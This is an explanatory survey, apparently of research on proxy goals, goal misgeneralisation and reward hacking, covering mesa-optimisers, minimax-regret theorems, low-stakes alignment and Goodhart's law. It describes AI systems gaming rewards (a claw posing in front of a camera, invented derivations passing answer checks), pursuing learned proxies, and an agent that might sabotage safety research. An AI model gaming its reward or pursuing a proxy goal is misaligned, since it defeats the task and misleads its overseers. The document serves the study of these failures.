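# Proxy goals and goal misgeneralisation: are mis-specified proxies the likely failure of learned agents?

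## What it means for a trained agent to pursue a proxy

A proxy goal leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations, but to different behaviour in some others. This matters in artificial intelligence because developers train modern systems on examples and rewards instead of programming goals into them directly, and find out afterwards how they behave. If two goals would have produced the same behaviour throughout training, developers cannot tell from good training results which one the system has learned. Researchers disagree about how often systems learn the wrong goal, and about how much this matters compared with other ways a trained system can fail.

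An agent is a system that takes actions in an environment, such as a program that plays a video game or a language model that works through a coding task. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. Today the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries things out, a reward function turns the results into a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters so that actions which led to high reward become more probable. The algorithm does this by gradient descent. It calculates which small change to each parameter would improve the score, makes all those changes at once, and repeats the process many times. This procedure favours whatever parameters score well, and no one enters a goal at any point.

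Language models go through a longer first stage. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe the usual recipe, in which developers pretrain a network on a huge body of data and then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model trains against the reward model's score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the quantity that this stage maximises as the average of

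r(x, y) − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and D measures how far the policy π has drifted from its starting model π_ref. The constant β sets how heavily drift is penalised. Some developers replace the human judges with another AI model, and many use automatic checks such as unit tests for mathematics and code. Each of these rewards captures only part of what the developers want. Wang and colleagues point out that a checker that looks only at the final answer gives a lucky guess with an invented derivation the same mark as a valid proof.

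Training also covers only some of the situations that an agent will meet. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, imagine an AI assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice usually met her friends in restaurants, so the proxy goal "book a restaurant" and the intended goal "arrange the meeting Alice would prefer" called for the same bookings. When the pandemic comes, Alice wants video calls, and the two goals call for different actions. This is called a distinguishing situation. A distribution shift is a change between training and use in how often each kind of situation occurs. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines the relevant shift as one in which distinguishing situations make up a share α of training and a larger share β of use. The worrying case is when α is close to zero and β is close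 to one.

We cannot tell from the training record what the assistant will do when the pandemic arrives. Shah and colleagues explain that two settings of the parameters can both score well on the training data and still behave differently on other inputs. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters, and on inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to settle on one solution among several that fit the training data equally well. Neural networks, for instance, lean towards simple functions. If "book a restaurant" is simpler to learn than "find out what Alice would prefer", the assistant may therefore learn to book a restaurant.

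### A proxy in the reward, or a proxy in the agent

A proxy can come from the reward the designer writes, or it can arise in the agent even when the reward is correct. Shah and colleagues distinguish these cases using three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers want, the design objective is the reward or score they actually build, and the revealed objective is whatever best describes the system's behaviour.

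Reward hacking comes from a gap between the ideal objective and the design objective. The agent scores well on a flawed reward or test without doing what that reward or test was meant to measure. This is also called specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their everyday example is a student who copies another's homework to get a good mark. Ngo and colleagues describe a robotics case in which human judges rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and the policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, where it looked like a grasp.

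Goal misgeneralisation comes from a gap between the design objective and the revealed objective. The training feedback was correct but consistent with more than one goal, and in a new situation the agent keeps its skills but uses them for an unintended goal. In a footnote, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from exploiting a flawed reward. An agent that exploits a flawed reward scores highly on that reward, as the claw in front of the camera does, while an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on its training reward. An assistant that books restaurants in a pandemic would score poorly if its bookings were still being scored.

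Real cases can be harder to classify. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its fine-tuning consisted mostly of innocent questions, for which "be informative" and "be informative unless it does harm" lead to the same answers. That would make it goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told the people rating the answers to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback itself was at fault. Shah and colleagues leave the case open. The terms are also used loosely. Wang and colleagues, for example, list goal misgeneralisation among terms synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. If the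 reward function was already right, improving it won't help, and the agent needs different training situations or a learning method with different biases.

Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure which tracked a goal stops tracking it once somebody optimises the measure hard. The economist Charles Goodhart coined it in the 1970s, as a joke in a footnote, after the statistical relationships that central banks used to steer the money supply broke down.

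AI safety researchers first applied Goodhart's law to the reward that the designer writes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists it among the sources of reward hacking. An office-cleaning robot's success might ordinarily be proportional to the bleach it uses, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. The same reasoning extends to a proxy that the agent has learned, because an agent that pursues its proxy hard enough can break the link that made the proxy a good guide in training, though some kinds of Goodhart effect do more damage than others.

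### Two definitions of goal misgeneralisation

"Uses its skills for an unintended goal" is vague, and two research groups have tried to make it precise. Langosco and colleagues, whose best-known agent learned to run to the end of a game level instead of to the coin that had always been there, based their definition on a distinction from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). An observer can describe a system as a device, by listing its response to each input, or as an agent, by naming what it optimises. Which description works better depends on the system. A falling stone is easier to describe with Newtonian physics, because saying that it wants to reach the ground still leaves its parabolic path to be explained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For the network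 that picked moves in the Go program AlphaGo, the device description is a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while the agent description is that it wants to win at Go.

The comparison can be made exact with probabilities. Write τ for a trajectory, the record of what the system did in the situations it met. Then

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over possible devices d

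where η is the weight that the observer gives to each candidate beforehand. The top line asks how probable this behaviour would be if the system were pursuing some goal or other, and the bottom line how probable it would be if the system were following some fixed table of responses. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation, on this definition, if in the new environment it earns low reward and p_agent is on average larger than p_device.

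Langosco and colleagues tested this on paths through a small grid maze. One path led reliably to the square where the goal had been in training, although the goal had since moved. Its negative log-probability, where lower means a better explanation, was 14.1 under the agent model and 30 under the device model, so with even prior odds the system was almost certainly an agent. Another path came from a policy that had memorised its route and got stuck when it started from a different square. Its figures were 72 and 69, which give about a 7 per cent chance that it was an agent. A policy that found the goal wherever it was placed also counted as an agent. The comparison of models therefore distinguishes competent from incompetent behaviour, but the low reward is needed to show that a competent system is pursuing the wrong goal.

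Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would cover any learning system, and they added the condition that the model must be capable of the intended goal. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning (a better prompt, or a small amount of further training) would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does that task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Alice's assistant would qualify if a little tuning would have been enough for it to set up the video call. If it had no means of making video calls, Shah's team would call this a capability failure, while under the Langosco team's definition it might still count as pursuing a wrong goal.

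Both definitions have weaknesses that their proposers admit. It is hard to choose a sensible weighting over all possible goals, and the sums become impossible to compute for large environments. The account of "capable" is provisional, and several goals may fit the same behaviour.

Neither definition requires the system to represent a goal internally. One uses probabilities that depend only on trajectories, and the other sets conditions on what the model does, or would do after a little tuning. AlphaGo's move-picking network can count as an agent on its own, without any search through possible continuations. An experimenter can therefore apply the definitions without knowing how to read a neural network, but this also limits what a positive result shows. Saying that the assistant "pursues restaurant bookings" summarises its conduct in one new setting and doesn't establish what it would do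 in a third. Shah and colleagues accept that on their definition a system's goal can change with its environment.

Ngo and colleagues use a stronger notion, in which a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to certain favoured outcomes. If an agent has one component that predicts the consequences of its actions and another that scores those consequences, and the scoring is biased, then better predictions make the agent more effective at achieving the wrong outcomes.

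### Learned optimisers

Informal worries of this sort go back to at least 2016. The claim that training might produce an optimiser which is aligned only to a proxy got its standard form from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. By an optimiser they mean a system that internally searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented within it. That is a fact about its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it does not search for anything; a person optimised it for the job. One could, they note, credit the cap with the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, which would be true and useless. (The device model in the definition of Langosco's team guards against this sort of empty goal.)

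Gradient descent is itself an optimiser, since it searches through parameters, and Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimiser and the criterion it uses the base objective. If the network it finds also runs a search, that network is a mesa-optimiser, and the criterion of its search is the mesa-objective. In symbols:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

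Training picks the parameters θ whose policy does best on the base objective. A mesa-optimiser's policy is the one that does best on its own objective, the mesa-objective. Because the base optimiser selects on the policy alone, it doesn't rule out any mesa-objective that produces good behaviour in training. A mesa-optimiser is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data, but not robustly beyond it. Suppose that every door in a set of training mazes is red, and the reward is for reaching a door. An agent that searches for red things will do perfectly in training, but in a maze with blue doors and red furniture it will go to the furniture.

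A proxy can be related to the base objective in different ways. A cleaning robot that values sweeping dusty floors will produce clean floors as a side effect, but it may scatter the dust again so it can keep sweeping. A robot that values having dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean floors as a means of collecting dust, until it finds another source, such as the soil in a potted plant.

Why should training produce a searching network at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Let an environment contain N kinds of task, each needing its own policy, and let the base optimiser have a budget P of optimisation to spend. It can spend f(x) of the budget on building a network able to do an amount x of searching by itself, and the remainder on tuning responses in advance, spread over all the tasks. Each task then receives

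(P − f(x)) / N + x

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) argues that in a more varied environment, training can tune the network less for each situation, so it is more useful for the network to search for solutions as it runs. The paper also gives two reasons to expect the mesa-objective to be a proxy. Working out how each action affects a remote goal takes more computation than working out how it affects a closer proxy. And more objectives match the base objective in training than match it everywhere, so the simplest candidates will probably be proxies. The paper offers an analogy with human beings and genetic fitness but no experiments, and it describes the conditions that produce mesa-optimisers as very poorly understood.

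The framework also introduced two widely used terms. Outer alignment means matching the base objective to what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means matching the mesa-objective to the base objective. Many writers now use "inner alignment" for goal misgeneralisation in general, but the two are different. Langosco and colleagues stress that a network can misgeneralise without running any search. A network that does search may also happen to have the right objective.

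### How likely, and how hard to prevent

There is little doubt that a trained agent can learn a proxy instead of the intended goal, but how likely this is remains unclear. Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions: training varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. Almost any realistic task meets both. The conditions are not sufficient, however, so the outcome also depends heavily on the agent's inductive bias. Shah and colleagues say that many of their examples were designed to show the failure, so they reveal little about how often it occurs. The question is whether mis-specified proxies are the likely failure, given that a trained agent might also learn the intended goal, exploit a flawed reward, or break down in unfamiliar surroundings.

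The other open question is whether it is harder to secure the right goal in situations that nobody has tested than to secure the right behaviour in the likely ones. Developers can sample the situations their system will probably meet, watch what it does and correct it, but they cannot do this for everything that stayed fixed during training. Shah and colleagues mention the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in rich countries as examples.

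## Why good behaviour in training does not settle the goal

Good results in training show a developer how an agent performs on average in the situations that training contained. Whether they also reveal its goal depends on how many of those situations distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved that if such situations are rare enough, an agent can pass training and still pursue a proxy afterwards. They also proved that a different training method would exclude this failure under two assumptions.

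### Levels, regret and Theorem 1

The proofs concern an agent that faces many levels. A level is one complete situation, such as a maze with its walls, a mouse and a piece of cheese in particular places. Training draws levels at random from some distribution. The intended goal is for the mouse to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. A policy's return on a level is the reward it collects there on average, with later reward counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its regret is the amount by which that return falls short of the best possible:

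regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is the level, π is the policy and V is the return under the intended goal. If the best route to the cheese is worth 0.9 and the mouse takes one worth 0.7, its regret is 0.2. If walls block every route to the cheese, every policy has zero regret because none could have done better.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. Mazes with the cheese in the top left corner are non-distinguishing because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy has regret greater than C on the intended goal. When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can run to the corner and stay there, losing the value of the cheese. The definition requires only one such policy because several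 policies may be optimal for the proxy. If walls cut off the corner, for instance, all policies do equally badly by the proxy, so going to the cheese and sitting still are both optimal for it.

As before, α and β are the shares of distinguishing levels in training and in deployment, but a level now counts as distinguishing only if it is C-distinguishing. Training never finds a perfect policy, so the developers count it as successful if the policy's average return comes within a tolerance ε of the best possible average. By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, there is a policy that passes training, acts optimally for the proxy throughout deployment, and falls short of the best possible return in deployment by more than βC.

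The proof constructs such a policy. The policy is optimal for the proxy on every level, and on each C-distinguishing level it picks an option with regret above C. It loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels. It can lose at most 1 on the others, because returns run from 0 to 1, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment it loses more than C on a share β of the levels. The result doesn't depend on a shortage of data, because the policy would still pass if the developers measured the training average exactly. If α is zero, it passes even with a tolerance of zero.

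### A worked example

Suppose that one training level in a hundred is distinguishing, while in deployment nine in ten are. Let C be 0.8 and let the developers accept a shortfall of 0.01. So α = 0.01, β = 0.9, C = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, and the proxy policy's losses are

in training: at most 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

in deployment: more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

Testing the finished agent on more levels of the same sort may not help much. If one level in a hundred is distinguishing, a test of 100 random training levels has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of including none. The developers would need about 300 levels for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, and about 30,000 if only one level in ten thousand were distinguishing. When one turns up, they see a single bad result among many good ones, which could just as well be an ordinary mistake. A handful of levels drawn from deployment would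 almost certainly expose the proxy, but the developers have to know what deployment will be like to draw them.

A loss of 0.72 measures only how far the agent falls short of the best possible result. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that such measures cannot separate harmful outcomes from merely disappointing ones. They propose comparing the agent's performance with a baseline, the value of what would happen if nobody deployed it. If the best possible return is 1, the proxy policy gets less than 0.28. Suppose it gets 0.25. If people would have had 0.1 without the agent, they are still better off with it, but if they would have had 0.9, it has done a great deal of damage. Even a robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, so falling below it need not be a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues therefore measure how far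 performance has dropped from the baseline towards the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. Theorem 1 includes neither reference point, so it shows that the agent can fail badly at its task but not how much harm follows.

### In what sense the goal is the harder problem

If deployment matched training, the proxy policy would lose at most 0.01 there too, and it would hardly matter which goal it had. The loss also stays small if the mix of levels changes only mildly. If no level is more than M times as common in deployment as in training, a policy that passed training loses at most Mε in deployment, because each level's regret counts at most M times as much as before. If the distinguishing levels became twice as common, the limit would be 0.02. In the worked example they become 90 times as common, so the limit is 0.9, which rules out almost nothing.

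The same arithmetic applies to a single kind of situation. If that kind makes up a share p of training, a policy that passes can have an average regret of at most ε/p on it. When ε is 0.01, the limit is 0.02 for a kind that makes up half of training and 0.1 for one that makes up a tenth. For a kind that makes up a hundredth, the limit is 1, the maximum possible regret, so passing training guarantees nothing about how the policy behaves in those situations.

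This gives a formal sense in which instilling the right goal is harder than producing the right behaviour in likely situations. Good behaviour in likely situations keeps the average loss low, and developers can estimate that average by sampling. A goal that works elsewhere must also keep regret low in situations that carry little weight in training, and a low average loss is no evidence that it does. Adding some distinguishing levels to training helps only with the kinds added. If these levels made up 5 per cent of training, a mouse that always ran to the corner would lose more than 0.04 and fail. But a mouse that went for the cheese except in one type of maze that made up 1 per cent of training would still pass.

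A safe AI does not need a goal that is right everywhere, though. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI's motivations need only add up to safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually encounters. He mainly has in mind a disposition to refuse certain actions, which is a weaker requirement than sharing people's long-term aims. In the terms of the theorem, a flaw that shows only on levels that never occur in deployment does no harm. But developers don't know beforehand which rare levels will occur.

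### When no single decision matters much

So far, training has ended before deployment, but developers can also keep training the policy. Suppose they add the levels that come up in deployment to the training data. Nine-tenths of the new data is then distinguishing levels. The corner-seeking policy loses more than 0.72 on this data and no longer passes, and a policy that does pass has an average regret of at most about 0.011 on the distinguishing levels. Retraining therefore removes the proxy, so what matters is how much harm the policy can do before then.

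In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that developers don't need to worry about distribution shift when the stakes are low. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This requires, among other things, that AI systems be unable to corrupt their own training quickly or to seize resources from humans. On his account, a system may behave poorly for a while after circumstances change, but retraining will correct it before it does much harm in total. The main difficulty left is outer alignment, which means finding a good enough objective to train on.

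Christiano also states this as a bound. Let ρ be the largest difference that any single decision can make to expected utility, supposing that the system behaves well from then on. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before a model trained on the latest data comes into use, and let T be the total number of decisions. The aim is for total utility to come within

O(ρ · k · √T)

of what an aligned system would have achieved, where O means "up to a constant factor". Since √T grows more slowly than T, the loss per decision shrinks over time. If the constant, ρ and k are all 1, then 10,000 decisions cost at most 100 in total, or 0.01 each, and a million decisions cost at most 1,000, or 0.001 each. The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

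To derive it, Christiano breaks the total loss into steps. The difference in loss between the actual history and a perfectly aligned one equals the sum, over all decisions, of the extra loss from making the actual decision instead of the aligned one, assuming good behaviour afterwards. Each decision therefore has its own extra loss, which training can reduce. A standard result about learning from a stream of data then limits the sum of these extra losses for gradient descent, provided that the loss function is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped).

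Christiano acknowledges that he cannot prove the bound for neural networks, because their loss functions are not convex, but he expects something similar to hold. He argues that if gradient descent fails to find the best policy, this should limit aligned and misaligned systems alike, so he would compare the system with the best policy that training can reach. He also wrote that he would revise his view if experiments showed that such bounds were a problem. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) has since reported a result of this kind. Networks that kept training on new data with standard methods gradually lost the ability to learn, until they did no better than a shallow network, one with very few layers. This happened both on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and in reinforcement learning. Developers could instead train a fresh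 network on all the data each time, but this is slower and so increases k. The finding makes it harder to assume that continued correction will work, but the basic argument still holds.

A more serious weakness is the assumption of a perfect objective. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use Christiano's argument without that assumption. Writing at the UK AI Security Institute, they outline how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. AI systems debate whether each of the agent's actions was right, a model of human judgement decides who won, and the developers keep retraining the agent on the results. Let e be the share of cases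 in which even a well-trained agent makes mistakes, for example because the judging is imperfect. The bound becomes

O(ρ · k · √T + ρ · e · T)

The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions. If e is 0.01 and the other numbers are as before, it adds 100 to the loss over 10,000 decisions, the same as the first term. Over a million decisions it adds 10,000, while the first term adds 1,000. In a low-stakes setting, lasting errors therefore eventually add more to the loss than adapting to new situations does. Retraining on the same faulty reward will not remove these errors.

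Low stakes do not guarantee safety either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. If humans can't understand what the AI systems are doing, he writes, such a world can still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces". The people giving feedback would have approved of each change, or at least not objected, so the failure would be in the reward rather than in how the agent generalised from it.

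### Irreversible mistakes

Retraining comes too late if one bad decision is enough to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues accept that two of the main claims in their safety argument fail when stakes are high, because developers can neither rely on retraining to keep the error rate down nor tolerate the errors that remain. They write that the low-stakes condition "probably will not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems". They still see a use for the argument, since carefully confined early systems might do research that makes later ones safer. But continued training may make even a confined system more capable, so that it could sabotage the research with fewer bad actions. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the most fundamental problem "generalization without room for mistakes". AIs have to reject catastrophically dangerous options, and nobody can safely test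 directly whether they will.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study this case mathematically. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle. The payoff of each decision is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities instead of their sum. An average loss of 0.01 per decision looked very good in the low-stakes bound. But if that loss is a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the agent's probability of avoiding one is only 0.37 over 100 decisions and about 1 in 23,000 over 1,000. The total risk, not just the average, therefore has to approach zero.

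An agent that could learn only by trial and error could not succeed here, so Plaut and colleagues let it ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the present situation. In general, if the share of decisions on which the agent asks falls toward zero, it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would always have avoided one. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough for ordinary online learning, there is an algorithm for which both the extra risk compared with the mentor and the rate of asking go to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this guarantee to agents that must also earn reward in an environment that their actions permanently change.

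These guarantees depend on an assumption about similarity, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. If the mentor chose an action in one situation, using it in another must lower the payoff by at most a constant times the distance between the two. This is a strong assumption for proxy goals. An assistant that looks only at Alice's calendar would treat a Friday during the pandemic as very close to a Friday before it, even though what Alice wants has changed completely. It would have a reason to ask only if its description of the situation placed the two Fridays far apart.

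Continued training therefore removes much of the difference between the two problems when stakes are low and the reward is right. The difference remains when a single failure may be irreversible, because developers then need the agent to have the right disposition before the situation arises.

### Theorem 2: training against the worst case

Instead of waiting for distinguishing situations to occur, developers can go looking for them. Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. The alternative that Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend is minimax regret. Here an adversary, in practice another program, looks at the current policy and chooses the distribution of levels on which its regret is highest. Training then searches for the policy whose worst case is least bad:

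min over π of max over Λ of regret(π, Λ)

where Λ is a distribution of levels and regret(π, Λ) is the average regret over it. By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of this minimum also comes within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there.

The adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution, so the policy's regret in deployment can't exceed its worst-case regret. If the agent can see which level it is in, a single policy can act optimally on all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum therefore has regret of at most ε under every distribution. In the worked example, this means a loss of at most 0.01 in deployment, where Theorem 1 allowed more than 0.72. A mouse that always ran to the corner would not meet this bound, because the adversary would choose only distinguishing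 levels and raise the mouse's regret above 0.8. Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best return under every possible distribution approximately minimises worst-case regret.

An adversary that minimised return would choose mazes in which walls shut off the cheese. Every policy scores zero there, so the mouse would learn nothing about whether to prefer the cheese or the corner. Regret in those mazes is also zero, so an adversary that maximises regret will avoid them.

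The guarantee assumes that the available levels include ones that distinguish the goal from the proxy, and that developers can train on those levels once the adversary has found them. The developers don't need to know the proxy in advance. In a simulated maze, they only have to move the cheese. It is much less clear how to train an agent on a major war, or on a pandemic before anyone has lived through one. If the available levels don't include such a situation in some form, the adversary can't choose it and Theorem 2 doesn't cover it.

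The reward must also be right on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues admit that in practice it may be wrong in just such corner cases. This is a problem because an adversary that searches for high regret will focus on unusual situations that the designers may never have considered. For Alice's assistant, someone must already have decided that a video call is the right answer in a pandemic. If the reward still favoured restaurant bookings, minimax training would teach the proxy more thoroughly than ordinary training. The low-stakes argument also depends on both of these assumptions. It relies on letting the distinguishing situations happen, which is acceptable only when they can do little harm.

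The guarantee also weakens if the adversary is imperfect. If it finds only distributions within some margin η of the worst one, the limit on the loss rises from ε to ε + η, so an adversary that misses the distinguishing levels altogether may guarantee very little. The guarantee weakens too if the agent can't tell which level it is in. Suppose some levels hide a reward worth 1 behind one of two identical doors and the agent gets a single try. It can only guess, with a regret of 0.5. The adversary can always obtain 0.5 from those levels, so training puts no pressure on the agent to reduce a regret of 0.4 elsewhere, and the guarantee for a deployment without such doors is only ε + 0.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that refining the objective could deal with this. In their maze experiments, existing methods of this kind made goal misgeneralisation less common but did not eliminate it.

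### From possible to likely

Theorem 1 shows that a policy of a certain kind exists, but not that training will produce it. A policy that pursues the intended goal also passes training, with zero regret, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one policy more than the other. We also can't infer the probability of the failure from an α of 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they describe the possibility of goal misgeneralisation and do not model inductive bias, on which its likelihood depends. Some writers try to establish which kind of goal is more likely by counting how many of each would fit the training data, but such arguments need an account of which goals training tends to produce.

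Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, supply part of such an account. They analyse an idealised learner, which spreads its belief over all settings of the parameters and shifts it as experience comes in. This learner trades regret against complexity. It can prefer a simpler policy to a better one as long as

δλ > (n / log n) · δG

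Here n is the number of training episodes, δG is the simpler policy's extra regret in training, and δλ is the better policy's extra complexity. Complexity means roughly how precisely the parameters must be set for the policy to work.

The formula connects α, the share of distinguishing levels, to the likelihood of failure. A proxy policy's extra regret in training is at most α, so the rarer the distinguishing levels, the longer the learner can keep preferring a simple proxy. If the intended goal is 200 units more complex than the proxy, the learner switches to the intended goal after about 250,000 episodes when the extra regret is 0.01, and after about 3 million when it is 0.001. If training contains no distinguishing levels, it never switches. These results assume that the proxy is simpler than the intended goal. If the intended goal is simpler, the learner has no reason to prefer the proxy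 at any stage.

Elliott and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real reinforcement learning, using a simplified version of the mouse and cheese in a grid without inner walls. In one group of 25 runs, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The typical mouse began by moving up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the corner, taking the cheese on the way if it could, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. Complexity estimates for these stages averaged about 28, 126 and 329. A developer who stopped training in the middle stage would have had a mouse that sought the corner, even though the training data clearly favoured the cheese.

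These results show that the failure is more than a logical possibility in one small environment where the proxy was simpler, but they don't establish how often it occurs in general. The formula describes the idealised learner, which weights all parameter settings at once, whereas gradient descent changes the parameters in small local steps. Elliott and colleagues regard the exact relation between the two as an open question.

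## When optimising a proxy damages the true goal

The corner-seeking mouse fails because deployment contains more mazes in which the cheese is away from the corner. A proxy can also fail when the environment hasn't changed, because an agent that pursues it hard enough creates unusual situations itself, as the cleaning robot does when it pours bleach down the drain. Goodhart's law describes such failures, and several groups have tried to prove when they happen and how bad they get. Most of their results concern a reward that somebody wrote down or fitted to data, so applying them to a goal an agent learned in training requires care.

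### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a measure can break its relationship to the goal.

- Regressional: the measure is imperfect, so choosing the highest scores also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone.
- Extremal: selection leads to a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A rule relating wind speed to height near the ground breaks down above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.
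- Causal: acting on the measure changes its connection with the goal. A teacher who alters the grades has not taught anybody anything.
- Adversarial: another agent with its own aims exploits the measure. When the British in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, people supposedly bred cobras to collect it.

The regressional effect is the mildest, although Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid it. Suppose a candidate's score is their true value on the goal plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. A candidate who scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point above average on the goal. Choosing a higher-scoring candidate still gets a better one on average, but the gain is smaller than the difference in scores. With the other three effects, raising the measure can stop improving results on the goal or make them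 worse.

The causal effect may occur in language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) supposes that informative answers tend to be longer. A reward model may then learn to give longer answers higher scores, and training against it produces longer answers that are no better. The paper argues that adversarial effects were unlikely in its experiments because the models were too weak to manipulate the reward model, and it warns against extrapolating its results to stronger models.

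### When the proxy leaves something out

Proxies can do a lot of damage when several things that people value draw on the same resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several features, where more of each is always better but resources are limited. The designer can include only some of these features in a robot's objective, and the robot then keeps improving that objective as far as resources allow.

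One of their examples is a recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. To represent users' limited attention, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and the system starts with the values 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16. As it shifts attention towards the first two, the total rises to 20, when all four values are 5. But revenue and engagement can still rise, so the system continues until the values are about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, when the total is 14.1, lower than at the start.

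The loss stops there in this example, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, going far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, as can happen with diminishing returns and rising costs. Second, at least one omitted feature can fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed objective that omits a feature eventually brings the total below any given level, whatever method is used, as long as it gets close enough to the objective's maximum.

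Much of this follows from assuming that every feature competes with every other and that the robot can trade them off freely. In practice, many of the things people value rise and fall together. A site that makes its users miserable may also lose revenue, and it might take a very capable system to raise revenue without also improving users' wellbeing. The model is better evidence about what happens once a system can increase one valued thing without the others than about how soon systems will be able to do so.

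Two remedies also follow from the model. The first is for the robot to leave the omitted features exactly as they were. Every gain in a suitable objective is then a real gain, but it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting many things that nobody has written down. The second is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals so that it names whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people respond. Christiano's low-stakes argument depends on a similar condition.

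### Almost any two rewards disagree somewhere

We might hope to find a proxy that is simpler than the true reward but still safe to optimise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines two reward functions as hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and improving the policy by one reward can never make it worse by the other.

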